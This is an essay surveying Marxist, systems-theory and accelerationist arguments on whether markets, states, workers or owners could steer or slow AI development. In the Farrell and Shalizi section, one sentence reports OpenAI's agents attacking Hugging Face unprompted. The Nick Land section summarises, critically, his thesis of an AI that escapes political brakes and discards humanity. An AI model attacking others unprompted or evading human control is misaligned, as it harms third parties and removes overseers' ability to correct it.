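In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026), Scott Timcke, a researcher at the University of Johannesburg, argues that weak profits elsewhere in the economy help explain the AI boom, because investors have few better places to put their money. Training costs keep rising, while price wars and free models limit what developers can charge. When a developer finds a more efficient method, competition pushes it to train a bigger model instead of saving the money. Timcke expects this to end in mergers, a fall in valuations, or an industry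 run like a utility with regulated returns.

Some of Timcke's evidence is out of date by his own figures. He cites Anthropic's valuation of $61 billion on revenue of $5 billion as a sign of speculation, but he also reports that by mid-2026 these had reached about $965 billion and $47 billion. A ninefold rise in revenue is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI companies struggle to find customers at prices that cover their costs. But investors were also valuing the company at about 20 times its revenue, up from 12, so they were betting even more heavily on future growth.

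A crash could slow AI development a lot, but it wouldn't count as steering, because nobody would have chosen it and it could ruin careful companies as easily as reckless ones.

### Control without a controller

*Mind Control Without Controller* (Degen, 2026) comes closest to the autonomy claim among the Marxist articles of 2026. Patrique Degen, a media theorist in Darmstadt, argues that people create economic value through the way they organise work and trade, but don't recognise it as their own doing and so obey it as an outside force. In his account, competition makes entrepreneurs accumulate capital even when they sincerely believe in their product. He compares the result to a cybernetic system, which regulates itself through feedback, and calls it "steering without steersman".

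His main example is social media. A social media company depends on advertising, which requires attention, so its software promotes whatever gets a reaction. Posts that provoke strong emotions therefore appear first without any editor deciding that they should.

But the company can change the software. Degen acknowledges that platforms have room to set their own rules, though he thinks the need for profit decides how they use it. How much a platform can steer then depends on how much profit it can give up, which varies between companies. He acknowledges that his account leaves out workers' resistance, and that the same history could be written as a struggle against capital. He also doesn't treat value as a non-human agent, since people produce it and could organise their work differently. Despite the title, his claim is therefore about as modest as Marx's.

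### Machines as the outcome of struggle

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher in Venice, writes the history that Degen leaves out. In his "labour theory of automation", he argues that machines copy the way people have already organised their work. In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony needed enormous tables of logarithms, so he split the calculation into steps simple enough for people who could only add and subtract. Charles Babbage saw that a machine could perform such steps and designed his Difference Engine to do so. Marx likewise says in the Fragment that work becomes more and more mechanical until a mechanism can take the worker's place.

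*Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) extends the theory to AI. Pieceworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform played a large part in making ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind modern image recognition. Pasquinelli argues that language models imitate how society divides up its tasks.

If machines copy the organisation of work, conflicts over that organisation affect the machines too. Pasquinelli draws here on the Belgian economist Ernest Mandel, who linked each technological revolution to earlier resistance by workers. Mandel saw the first as an answer to British workers' struggle for a shorter day. He connected the second with the strength of craft unions, which managers tried to break with time-and-motion methods, and the third with unions of assembly-line workers. David Noble's study of machine tools supports a similar view of that technology.

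This gives workers influence, but often not the kind they want. In Mandel's history, when workers resist, employers buy machines to get around them, so workers change the direction of technology without gaining control of it. To steer AI, workers would have to stop a system they opposed or get one they preferred. Pasquinelli believes automation could serve fair pay and sustainability in a different kind of economy, but Mandel's examples don't show that workers can achieve this in the present one.

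AI researchers may have a better chance. Timcke reports nine-figure signing bonuses for the most sought-after. A company that pays someone $100 million to join must find that person very hard to replace, and would have trouble if a few dozen such people refused to work on a project. But they might not keep this advantage for long if AI takes over more of their research.

Pasquinelli also argues that AI can never be autonomous because it needs fresh human material. Models trained on the output of other models can deteriorate, a problem researchers call model collapse. But developers can also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which reduces the need for new human writing. His argument from history seems stronger.

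### Technofeudalism

Pasquinelli thinks AI tends towards monopoly because its developers try to capture a whole society's knowledge. Some writers conclude that a few owners now hold the power that Marx attributed to competition. The economist Cédric Durand argued in *Technoféodalisme* (2020) that digital giants profit by controlling data and software that others can't do without, much as feudal lords controlled land. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, went further in *Technofeudalism* (2023) and argued that capitalism had been replaced. He has since restated his case for Marxist readers on ZNetwork.

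Varoufakis calls the machinery of the big platforms "cloud capital". Ordinary capital goods help to make products, while cloud capital changes people's behaviour. When Amazon recommends a bicycle that another company made, it can take up to 40 percent of the price. He calls this share cloud rent. Buyers and sellers on Amazon meet only when an algorithm matches them, so he compares the site to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. He says platforms compete as medieval lords did over peasants, by capturing users instead of offering lower prices. He expects AI assistants to strengthen their hold, because leaving an assistant that remembers years of your life would be much more painful than switching shops.

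The writer Evgeny Morozov replies in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) that capitalists have always used rent, monopoly and political power alongside production. He sees Google as an ordinary capitalist firm that invests huge sums to produce search results as a commodity. Varoufakis answers on ZNetwork that search results aren't commodities because Google doesn't sell them to the people who search. He accepts that AI subscriptions are commodities, and that calling the change a break with capitalism is "a matter of judgement, not calculation".

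Whatever the system is called, a company can have power over its users without being free to slow down. A medieval lord could command his peasants and still have to buy armour because his neighbour was buying it. Varoufakis himself writes on ZNetwork that companies which go on selling AI as a product will have to switch to collecting cloud rent "or perish", which applies a version of the company-level claim to the supposed lords. His forecast looks doubtful so far, since Timcke attributes Anthropic's growth to business customers who pay for its products.

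If Varoufakis is right about lock-in, however, the owners may gain more freedom than they have now. A company whose customers can't leave can release its next model late without losing them. But it can also ignore what they want, so outsiders would have little means of demanding such a delay or any other restraint.

### Why many Marxists doubt that the state can steer

The obvious alternative is government, but Marxists have long disagreed about how far a capitalist state can act against capital. Ralph Miliband, a British political scientist, emphasised in *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969) that senior officials and business leaders come from the same circles and share the same outlook. The Greek political theorist Nicos Poulantzas replied that the state's place in a capitalist society would lead it to protect that society, whatever the backgrounds of the people who ran it. Different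 officials and less lobbying might change AI policy a great deal if Miliband was right, but would change it much less if Poulantzas was.

Fred Block, an American sociologist, explained in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977) how such pressure could work without any conspiracy. Governments need jobs and tax revenue, which depend on private investment. If a policy worries business owners, each invests a little less for their own reasons. Unemployment rises, revenue falls, voters become angry and the government retreats. A US government considering strict limits on AI in 2026 had reason to worry about this, because AI spending was becoming a large part of the economy. Non-Marxists have reached similar conclusions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Black Hole of Capitalism* (2024), Fox follows the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari in saying that capitalist states exist only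 to keep capital, goods and labour moving.

Block allowed for exceptions during a war or a depression, when governments can worry less about business confidence and pressure from workers can push them into reforms that business opposes. He also described governments as dependent on investment in general. A government that limits AI training may lose some data centres, but other industries could absorb part of the money, and some of them might welcome the limits.

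In 1988 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used a mathematical model to test whether governments must give in to investors. In a simple example of their reasoning, an owner has £100 of profit, which she can spend now or invest for a year at 10 percent. The government takes half of whatever owners spend on themselves but doesn't tax what they invest. She can have £50 worth of goods now, or wait until she has £110 and get £55 worth. Waiting still earns her 10 percent, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less.

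If the tax instead starts next year, she can spend the full £100 today or get £55 worth of goods later, so she spends it today. Investment falls because owners expect the tax, and can recover once it is in force. Limits on AI training would work differently, since they reduce what the investment itself can earn. But the example refutes the general claim that a policy which costs owners money must permanently reduce investment.

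The Chinese state steers the direction and use of AI, though it pushes for more of it. According to Timcke, Beijing, Shanghai and other cities issue vouchers that cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of training AI, and the national government directs computing work to inland provinces with plentiful energy. The strategy emphasizes using AI throughout the economy more than having the best model. The provinces also compete with one another, so much that Xi Jinping warned them in 2025 that they need not all develop AI at once. Even a state with this much power over companies can have trouble restraining its local governments.

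### Who could steer on each view

The accounts disagree about who has power, so different events would count against them.

| View | Who can steer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital as an independent force** (Dyer-Witheford and colleagues, Degen) | No one, unless society takes control of investment | A lasting limit on AI in an economy where investment stays private |
| **Machines as the outcome of struggle** (Pasquinelli) | Organised workers | Large, repeated refusals that leave AI systems unchanged |
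| **Technofeudalism** (Durand, Varoufakis) | A few owners | Owners with captive customers who still can't afford to slow down |
| **Structural dependence** (Block) | The state, in an emergency or under strong popular pressure | Governments that keep strict limits in calm times, against united business opposition |

The Factory Acts come close to meeting the first test, though for working hours rather than AI, because they lasted while investment stayed private. A defender of the first view could reply that capital kept growing by other means, but steering AI doesn't require capital to stop growing. If a law led developers to spend less on larger models and more on making existing ones safe, they might accumulate as much capital as before, and the law would still have changed the course of AI development.

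## Systems theory: an economy that no one directs from outside

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) thought that politics and the economy work with such different distinctions that neither can give the other instructions. Marxists who doubt that governments can restrain capital usually blame governments' dependence on private investment, but Luhmann's reason would hold even if investors had no political influence. If he was right, the system-level claim is as true of other businesses, such as bakeries, as it is of AI companies.

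### Communications, codes and payments

Luhmann's theory starts from the claim, made in *Ecological Communication*, that society consists only of communications and that human beings belong to its environment. Purchases, verdicts and votes are communications. They can't happen without people, but private thoughts have no social effect until somebody communicates them. Luhmann says the same of dangers in a passage that Mölders (2021) quotes in *Irritation Design*, writing that fish or humans may die from swimming in polluted rivers with no social effect as long as nobody communicates about it.

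The second step is that modern society has divided into systems with different functions. Each system has its own yes-or-no distinction, which Luhmann calls a code. Mayntz and Scharpf (2005), in *Politische Steuerung*, list three codes: courts distinguish legal from illegal, the economy distinguishes paying from not paying, and politics distinguishes having power from not having it. Science distinguishes true from false. The same event therefore means something different in each system. Luhmann said that when faced with pollution, politicians make speeches, companies raise prices, and scientists start research projects that reveal how much more they don't know.

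The third step uses a term from biology, "autopoiesis", which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined for the way a living cell produces the parts it consists of. Luhmann thought the economy similarly consists of payments that make further payments possible. A developer can pay Nvidia for chips because investors and customers have paid the developer, and Nvidia can then pay its suppliers, who pay their staff. The economy is closed in the sense that only payments can be part of this chain. A court ruling may cause a payment but can't take the place of one. The economy still needs people, electricity and courts, and events elsewhere can disturb it, or "irritate" it in Luhmann's terms, but what follows depends on who then pays whom.

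Luhmann's economy resembles Marx's circuit of capital, except that in Marx's circuit the second sum of money has to be larger than the first. Luhmann's economy needs only further payments and could continue for centuries without growing, so his theory contains no drive to accumulate. It offers less support for the autonomy claim than Marx's "automatic subject" does, even though it leaves people with less control.

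### How a safety law reaches a company

Suppose a parliament requires outside tests before any company releases a new AI model. Members of parliament consider the next election when they vote, and judges will ask only whether a release was legal. One company's managers calculate that the tests would cost $30 million and that the two-month delay would lose $100 million in sales. The fine for skipping the tests is $500 million, but the company's lawyers put the chance of a fine at 20 percent. Obeying the law would cost $130 million, compared with an expected $100 million for ignoring it, so the company skips the tests. The regulator then hires more inspectors, which raises the chance of a fine to 40 percent. The expected cost of ignoring the law is now $200 million, so the company runs the tests.

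The law affected the company's decision only as a cost, so nobody there had to believe that untested models are dangerous. Luhmann thought that most attempts to steer the economy work this way. Mölders quotes him describing them as interference "in the relative attraction of the programmes". The managers will probably look for the cheapest test that satisfies the law. A smaller developer that can't afford $130 million may close, which the legislators never intended. Luhmann pointed out that environmental rules can also bankrupt companies.

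In 1988 Niklas Luhmann concluded that the political system can steer only itself. He accepted that its decisions have enormous effects on the rest of society, but denied that this counts as steering. He also compared economic policy to a Hopi rain dance.

Yet the company in the example did test its model, as the legislators wanted, so they steered it in the ordinary sense of the word. Luhmann's argument shows that legislators can't make a company act for their reasons, but not that they can't get the result they want. The limitation is still real, because a company that cares only about the fine will stop testing when the inspectors leave.

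### Scharpf's reply

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf made much the same objection to Luhmann in person at a congress in Darmstadt in September 1988. Hepp and Schmidt (2017) reprint his talk in *Auf der Suche nach der Problemlösungsfähigkeit der Politik*, a collection of his essays. Scharpf said that if Luhmann were right, it would be surprising how much works. Oil companies had protested against unleaded petrol and then sold it when environmental policy required them to. Schools had introduced the new mathematics after political intervention and later abolished it. Scharpf admitted that his examples were trivial. He had chosen clear-cut ones because Luhmann had never properly explained where influence ends and steering begins.

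Scharpf thought the theory went wrong by leaving out actors. A code may be closed, but a company employs lawyers, accountants and researchers, and has to move between their ways of thinking to survive. Officials can learn to do this too. As Scharpf put it, you don't need to speculate in currencies to work out how speculators will react to a decision. The regulator in the example can make the same calculation as the company and hire inspectors accordingly.

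Scharpf thought steering an economy was difficult. Competing companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so a government has to change the outcome for all of them at once. Scharpf believed that governments, or agreements between organised interests, could do this within one country until the 1970s. As markets for goods and capital became international, governments could no longer protect domestic companies from foreign competitors that did not follow the same rules. They could regain control only by building authority on a larger scale, such as across Europe. The system-level claim therefore holds only where the market is larger than the territory in which a rule applies. AI developers compete across most of the world, so a rule would have to apply across a similarly large territory to steer them, which would be difficult to achieve.

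In 2004, Mayntz and Scharpf won a prize founded in Luhmann's memory and returned to the dispute in their acceptance lecture. They said they could have answered the question of whether steering was possible like the old Baptist who was asked about infant baptism: "Believe in it? Man, I've seen it done!" They conceded that governments had lost much of their control over the economy since the 1970s, but blamed the governments' own decisions, above all the abolition of controls on moving capital abroad. Trade and foreign investment had peaked just before the First World War and did not return to that level until the late 1980s. In between, governments had closed their economies off from one another. The process was therefore reversible, but the reversal came with two world wars and a depression, and few people would accept such conditions to slow the AI industry.

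Renate Mayntz, the sociologist who wrote the lecture with Scharpf, later became more doubtful. In her handbook chapter *Steering*, she still credits the state with important powers. It can refuse to ratify the rules an industry writes for itself, and the threat of intervention helps quarrelling companies to compromise. But she concludes that forcefully guiding a process towards a defined end is "an illusion" in such an interdependent world. Her conclusion is close to Luhmann's, but she bases it on complexity rather than closed codes. Her reason leaves more hope for modest goals, since a rule about one kind of test has fewer side effects than a plan for a whole industry.

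### Habermas's objection and steering through context

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had been arguing with Luhmann since they published a book of their exchanges in 1971. He objected that a theory that explains everything by its function gives no way to judge whether the function is worth serving. In the example, Luhmann's theory helps to predict whether the company will pay for the tests. A citizen might want to ask whether anyone should be building the model at all, and none of the codes addresses that question.

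Habermas agreed that money and power coordinate much of modern life without anyone having to be persuaded. But he wanted them to remain answerable to what people can agree on through discussion, and he came to see law as the way to carry public demands into companies and ministries. Kjaer (2006), in *Systems in Context*, argues that his and Luhmann's positions moved closer together in the 1980s and 1990s. Habermas's objection is a good reason not to treat the economy's results as beyond criticism. It doesn't answer Luhmann's doubt about whether the criticism will have the effect critics want, because companies still treat a law as a cost even when it comes from the best public debate.

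The sociologist Helmut Willke and the legal scholar Gunther Teubner accepted that outsiders can't command a closed system, but thought they could use law to change the conditions around it so that it examined its own effects. Mölders recounts that they first relied on law that sets up procedures, such as round tables, rather than prescribing results. Willke hoped that organisations would come to see themselves as part of everybody else's environment and drop the options that others couldn't accept.

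For AI, this might mean requiring developers to insure against harm to outsiders, instead of requiring a specific test. Suppose the insurer charges $10 million for a tested model and $150 million for an untested one. With testing and delay still costing $130 million, the company pays $140 million if it tests and $150 million if it doesn't, so it tests. It also has a reason to invent cheaper and better tests that no legislator would have thought of. But the premium is hard to set, because insurers calculate it from past losses, and there are hardly any for the kind of AI disaster that people worry about most.

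Teubner later put more faith in journalists, protest movements and trade unions, because a multinational company can move away from a law more easily than from a bad reputation. Mayntz and Scharpf mention the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform that Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic in 1995. Customers boycotted its petrol stations and the company abandoned the plan. Shell would not have known from the lost sales alone what to do differently, but the environmental campaign that came with them made it clear. Mölders adds that campaigners can design their messages to be hard to ignore, for instance by releasing leaked documents in stages or giving lawmakers a few concrete cases instead of a mass of data. He also notes that the capacity to do this is very unequal, and an AI company can afford to hire its own campaigners.

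### Hayek and the knowledge in prices

Mayntz and Scharpf count the economist Friedrich Hayek, alongside Luhmann and the neo-Marxists, among those who thought steering was bound to fail, though Hayek was glad of it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he gave the example of tin. When it becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The knowledge needed for this adjustment is scattered among thousands of people, and no planner could collect it in time. Hayek called an arrangement that arises this way a spontaneous order, and thought that officials who tried to direct it would replace the knowledge of many with that of a few.

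The argument applies well to some decisions about AI. If a chip factory burns down, the price of computing power rises, and a hospital may switch to a smaller model without hearing of the fire. But prices reflect only the things that somebody has to pay for. If a model makes a biological attack easier, the harm falls mostly on people who neither buy nor sell the model, and the price of a subscription stays the same.

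In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek noted that a factory's owner doesn't bear all the harm from its smoke, and he accepted compulsory precautions with poisons and limits on working hours. He objected much more to officials choosing what an industry should produce than to general rules that bind every producer equally. A law requiring safety tests for all models could meet that standard, but a government target for how fast AI should improve probably could not.

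### Markets, bureaucracies and language models as summaries

Hayek's point about prices also led the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi to describe markets and bureaucracies, in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, as much older cousins of large language models. Their longer essay *AI as Social Technology* explains the resemblance. A price summarises a complicated situation in one number, a census sorts millions of lives into a few categories, and a language model condenses an enormous body of writing. Each summary makes manageable something no person could take in whole, but it also discards information.

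Some people can get rich from the details a market leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed poor grain with just enough good grain for the whole batch to qualify for a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt cheated, but had trouble organising against rules that looked merely technical.

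Something similar could happen with AI models if buyers compare them by test scores that leave out safety. A developer that spent money on safety would get no credit for it, just as a farmer got no credit for grain that was better than its grade required. A public body that added safety to the scores could change what developers compete for without telling any of them what to build. This would be a milder intervention than a pause, which works against competition.

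*AI as Social Technology* firmly rejects the autonomy claim. Neither markets nor bureaucracies have anything that deserves to be called an intention, although people have long treated them as intelligent beings with good or evil plans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also calls it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. That position was easier to defend before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unprompted. Comparing a model to a library catalogue or a price works better when the model answers questions than when it carries out long tasks. The argument about markets doesn't depend on this comparison, though, because a market can lack intentions even if some of the software trading in it acquires them.

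### Carissimo and Korecki's model of Capital

Carissimo and Korecki (2024), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, take the opposite view and try to describe capital's agency mathematically. The two ETH Zurich researchers accept Hayek's view that the economy's order emerges without a director, but they doubt that this order reflects what participants want, since most people want to protect nature and avoid wars, while capital keeps growing by destroying nature and selling weapons. They concede that capital can also grow by improving nature, and that trade does better in peacetime.

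They define Capital as a "historical agential system" that arises within society. It consists of quantified value and whatever acts to maximise it. "Historical" means that what the system can do next depends on what has happened before. "Agential" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward. An agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, and its environment then produces the next observation. The agent is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, given the whole history so far.

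Capital comes in small equal units, like cents. Each unit lets whoever controls it observe certain things and take certain actions. For example, money invested in a bakery lets its owner see flour prices and buy flour. Some actions create new units, which allow further observations and actions. The options also change over time, because inventions such as the computer create new ones and irreversible actions eliminate others.

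Units under common control form a partition, and the agent controlling it may be a person, a company, a nation or an algorithm. The more units in a partition, the greater its agency. An agent's goal is to maximise

π = Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the new capital that its partition gains in period *t*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that sets how much future gains count. Suppose a developer can release a model now and earn 100 this year and 20 in each of the next two, or test it for a year and earn nothing, then 80 and 80. With γ at 0.5, releasing now is worth 115 and testing first is worth 60. With γ at 0.9, releasing now is worth 134.2 and testing first 136.8. An agent that cares only about accumulation may therefore still be careful, if it is patient enough and care pays.

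Carissimo and Korecki conclude that Capital is artificially intelligent only in proportion to the share of decisions that optimisation produces. They distinguish qualitative sources of decisions, such as the ethical values of an owner who turns down a weapons contract, from quantitative ones, which they regard as forms of optimisation, the mathematical search for the highest value of something. By AI they mean deep learning models, which are trained through optimisation and can handle more data than any human. Markets also process more quantified value than any participant can, so Capital resembles AI in both respects when optimisation drives decisions. Even then, they deny that Capital has any intent, as they do for language models.

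On this view, Capital becomes more artificially intelligent whenever a company replaces a manager with software. This assumes that the software optimises, which may not hold for language models. *AI as Social Technology* points out that training optimises a language model's parameters, but the finished model is not itself an optimiser. A language model running a company might imitate human managers, including their scruples.

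### What the model assumes and how to test it

The model assumes that capital agents want to accumulate and doesn't explain why. Marx at least explained what happens to an owner who doesn't pursue accumulation, who loses money on every article. Carissimo and Korecki have no equivalent, because they define every reward of capital as a natural-number multiple of the smallest unit. Rewards therefore can't be negative, and a company can't make a loss or go bankrupt, although their text discusses economic crises. The model as written is no evidence for the company-level claim. Allowing negative rewards would be simple, but the model would also need rivals whose success causes the losses.

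The agents' goals also differ from Capital's supposed goal of growth. Each agent tries to enlarge its own partition, which doesn't mean that the total grows as fast as it could. If the numbers in the two-company table are profits, two companies that race earn 4 between them, and two that slow down earn 6. An agent in control of both would slow down, but separate agents race, and Capital ends up smaller. Capital is therefore a poor candidate for having a goal of its own, since its parts limit its growth by pursuing theirs.

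Carissimo and Korecki don't fit their model to data, and they leave validation to future studies of crises, wealth transfers and the distribution of capital. They also don't specify which findings would count against the model. A better start would be to infer companies' aims from their behaviour instead of assuming them. Researchers could use half of a company's past decisions to estimate how much weight it gave to profit, market share and safety, then test how well the estimate predicts the other half. If profit alone predicted those decisions as well as all three aims together, the assumption about accumulation would have some support.

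Researchers could also study companies before and after they hand decisions to software. If the model is right, decisions should follow expected returns more closely afterwards, and a change of chief executive should affect them less. This would be a fair test of the claim about optimisation, and it would provide direct evidence on whether owners can still control their companies.

A third possibility uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability that Carissimo and Korecki extend to Capital. If two units of capital each have two equally likely outcomes, independent of each other, their combined entropy is 2 bits. If one owner moves them together so that their outcomes always match, it falls to 1 bit. Mergers should therefore make investment more predictable, and company records could show whether they do. But most other theories of management would predict the same, so a positive result would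 be only weak evidence for this one.

### Who could slow AI development by a year

Suppose a country's voters want its AI developers to spend an extra year on their next generation of models. Luhmann would say that parliament can pass a law but can't decide how the developers respond to it, and that some may move abroad. Scharpf would say that the voters can get the extra year, provided that governments acting together also have authority over the developers' main competitors.

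Habermas would let voters decide, provided they can debate the question in public and turn the outcome into law. Willke and Teubner would look to insurers, courts and campaigners, who can raise the cost of moving fast but can't aim for a delay of exactly twelve months. Hayek would let legislators set safety rules for everyone and would accept whatever delay resulted, but he wouldn't let officials choose its length. In Farrell and Shalizi's account, the people who design the tests that customers and regulators use to judge a model have some influence.

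In Carissimo and Korecki's model, the people best placed to grant the delay are those who control a great deal of capital and are willing to base decisions on something other than its growth. They could lose that power by leaving more and more of their decisions to software that maximises returns.

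## Nick Land's claim that capitalism is itself an artificial intelligence

Nick Land thinks capitalism and AI are the same thing, whereas Carissimo and Korecki compared capital to an AI but denied that it has any intent. In remarks to a 2014 conference, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land said that this identity was the only question that had guided his work for twenty years. "Teleological" means relating to ends or goals, and Land believes that capitalism and AI research are one process heading toward one result. This is the boldest version of the autonomy claim, and accelerationism, the movement that grew up around it, has since found readers among Silicon Valley investors.

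### The argument in five steps

Land wrote his 1990s essays in the slang of cyberpunk fiction, and they are hard to follow. Two of them, *Machinic Desire* (1993) and *Meltdown* (1994), appear in the collection *Fanged Noumena* (2011). He restated the theory in *Teleoplexy* (Urbanomic, 2014) and more plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). Together, these texts contain a five-step argument.

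1. Markets and technology form a positive feedback loop. Profit pays for better machines, and better machines bring in more profit. A thermostat works by negative feedback, which pushes a room back towards a set temperature. Nothing in Land's loop pushes back, so it "grows in order to grow".
2. Prices let the loop measure itself. A company's share price is an estimate of what its technology will earn, so trading keeps redirecting money towards the machines that traders expect to be most productive.
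3. The loop selects for intelligence. Firms that calculate and predict better tend to earn more and can buy more computing power. In this way, Land writes, markets "learn to manufacture intelligence".
4. Politics acts as a brake, but the loop gets round it. Land calls the defenders of the existing order, governments above all, the "Human Security System". When one state holds an invention back, its makers can take it to a rival.
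5. The final product is a machine intelligence that has no need of people. Wages are a cost, so firms replace workers with machines wherever they can, and eventually humanity itself is a "drag" on the process.

*Machinic Desire* illustrates the last step by comparing people to the clay in the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's hypothesis about the origin of life. Cairns-Smith suggested that life began with clay crystals that copied themselves. Carbon molecules formed on the crystals, gradually took over the copying and then no longer needed the clay.

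The same essay describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". *Teleoplexy* suggests a reading that doesn't require time travel. Investors who expect AI to be worth trillions pay for data centres now, so a machine that doesn't exist yet already affects what people build. But only the forecast affects them, and investors have also spent heavily on technologies that never arrived.

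*Meltdown* dates thresholds in the acceleration of history to 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, from 256 years down to one, so the series can never get past 2012. By contrast, an ordinary fund that earns 10 percent a year and reinvests all of it keeps doubling about every seven years. To match the pattern of Land's dates, each doubling would have to take half as long as the one before, and the total time, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, would never exceed 14 years.

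It is hard to tell how seriously Land meant the dates, but they expose a gap in step 1. Reinvesting profit in machines makes an economy grow, but growth speeds up only if each generation of machines makes the next one come sooner. That may happen once AI designs AI, but the feedback loop doesn't guarantee it.

### What Land takes from Marx, Deleuze and Guattari, and the Austrian economists

Land draws on Marx's circuit of capital for the idea that accumulating the means of production becomes an end in itself. He also quotes an 1848 speech in which Marx supported free trade because it would hasten the revolution. But Land rejects the labour theory of value. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, an interview by the Melbourne philosopher Vincent Lê, he says that Marx worked the theory out so thoroughly that he showed it to be inconsistent. Without the labour theory, automation no longer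 threatens profit in the way Marx expected, and capital could keep growing without workers.

Accelerationism takes its slogan from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who asked in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further in its direction and "accelerate the process". They thought capitalism breaks up old customs and borders, which they called deterritorialization, but that states, nations and families keep coming back. The Lithuanian philosopher Linartas Tuomas argues in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (2022) that Land concentrates on the first tendency and neglects the second. Land told Lê that Deleuze and Guattari have "zero authority" over him and that he doesn't care what they wanted.

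Land draws on the Austrian school of economics, starting with Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea of "roundaboutness". For example, someone who stops fishing by hand for a week to weave a net eats less now in order to catch more later. Saving and making the tool are a single act, so Land treats economics and technology as one "techonomic" process. He also takes the idea of spontaneous order and the view of prices as a way of processing information from Hayek.

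Land also admires Ludwig von Mises, the most systematic of the Austrian economists. But Lê points out that Mises repeatedly denied that the market was an autonomous machine, and traced everything in it to individual people's decisions. One can evidently share Land's enthusiasm for free markets and still reject his claim that they are autonomous.

### The brakes that Land admits

Land mainly faults the Austrians for ignoring politics. Owners hold ordinary property only with a government's permission, he told Lê, so a theory of capitalism has to explain how capital could defend itself. He thinks the American blogger Curtis Yarvin came closest to explaining this with "sovereign property", which needs no higher authority to protect it because the state itself is a corporation. No major economy works like that, so governments can still withdraw their permission, which weakens step 4.

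Other parts of the interview weaken the claim further. Land says that capitalism began in northern Italy because the city states there could not coordinate. A military engineer could carry a technique from one city to another, and each city had to worry about what the others would do with it. Chinese society, he says, was "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening". He expects that China would contain capitalism again if it dominated the world and no longer faced competition. Before large language models appeared, he feared that Western politics was destroying capitalism too, though he now finds that despair "a bit overstated".

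So Land thinks the system-level claim holds only while states compete. Scharpf held much the same view, though he wanted governments to coordinate and Land does not. Land also agrees with Lê's suggestion that society can't leave the track it is on but can speed up or slow down. Changing the speed is a form of steering, the form several AI executives said they wanted in 2026. Someone could accept everything Land says in the interview and still consistently campaign for a slower pace.

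### Noys and Brassier on who acts

The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" for a position he opposed, that the way past capitalism is to intensify it. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) he warns against movements that turn technology "from a social reality into a mythic force", because people then stop asking who controls it. Oscar Tyler, a doctoral student at Newcastle University, makes a related point in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*. He thinks Land mistakes a historical tendency for an agent, which obscures the roles of labour, law and colonial violence. If a company releases a model before its testers have finished, somebody chose the release date, and blaming capital leaves an investigator with nobody to question.

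In *Machinic Desire*, Land argued that greed explains little about a capitalist's attempt to double $10 billion, because the drive to expand is about as impersonal as anything could be. Marx said much the same of factory owners, and it is a good point wherever competitors are close behind. But it doesn't make capital an agent, because the pressure on the capitalist can come entirely from customers, investors and rivals who each have their own reasons.

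Ray Brassier, a philosopher who studied under Land and co-edited his essays, raises a different problem, which the theorist Alex Williams summarised in e-flux in 2013. Land treats thinking as one more material process, so he can't distinguish a thought that someone has good reason to believe from one that merely occurs. His theory therefore can't justify itself and can only excite its readers. The instruction to accelerate the process has a similar problem, because people can't follow it if they have no agency and can also disobey it if they do.

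Land's reply to Lê draws on Calvinism. Calvinists believed that God had settled everything in advance but kept the idea of human agency, and Land admits that they never reconciled the two. An accelerationist could say that accelerationist essays are part of capital's plan, much as a Calvinist might say that sermons are part of God's. This would explain why people write such essays, but it gives readers no reason to follow their recommendations.

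### Srnicek and Williams on keeping the technology

Williams and Nick Srnicek, another political theorist, tried to separate technology from capitalism in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), the founding text of left accelerationism. In e-flux, Williams argued that capitalism was holding technology back and offered little more than "marginally improved consumer gadgetry". He proposed taking over existing systems of finance, production and logistics to serve collective ends. He also accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, arguing that an economy can move ever faster while its basic rules stay the same.

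The remark about gadgets looks wrong now that AI does much of the work of building its successors, but the proposal doesn't depend on that remark. Williams also mentions the Soviet and American space programmes, which advanced quickly under government direction and with little prospect of profit. They are good evidence that rapid technological change doesn't need a market, but not that it doesn't need competition, because the two governments were racing each other.

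Land called the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial" and wrote that anything that can keep driving acceleration is capital "necessarily, or by essence". This makes his claim true by definition. If a public laboratory with no customers or investors trained the world's most capable model, that would be a counterexample to his theory under the ordinary meaning of capital, but under his definition the laboratory would itself count as capital.

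### Whether a feedback loop has a purpose

An avalanche is a positive feedback loop, since sliding snow loosens more snow, but people don't generally think of it as having a goal. Neon Vagabond's *Trying to explain teleoplexy and retrocausality*, a sympathetic account of Land, counts a system as having a goal, even without a mind, if feedback moves it towards some state and it continues towards that state when disturbed. Biologists call such apparent purpose teleonomy, a term Land also uses.

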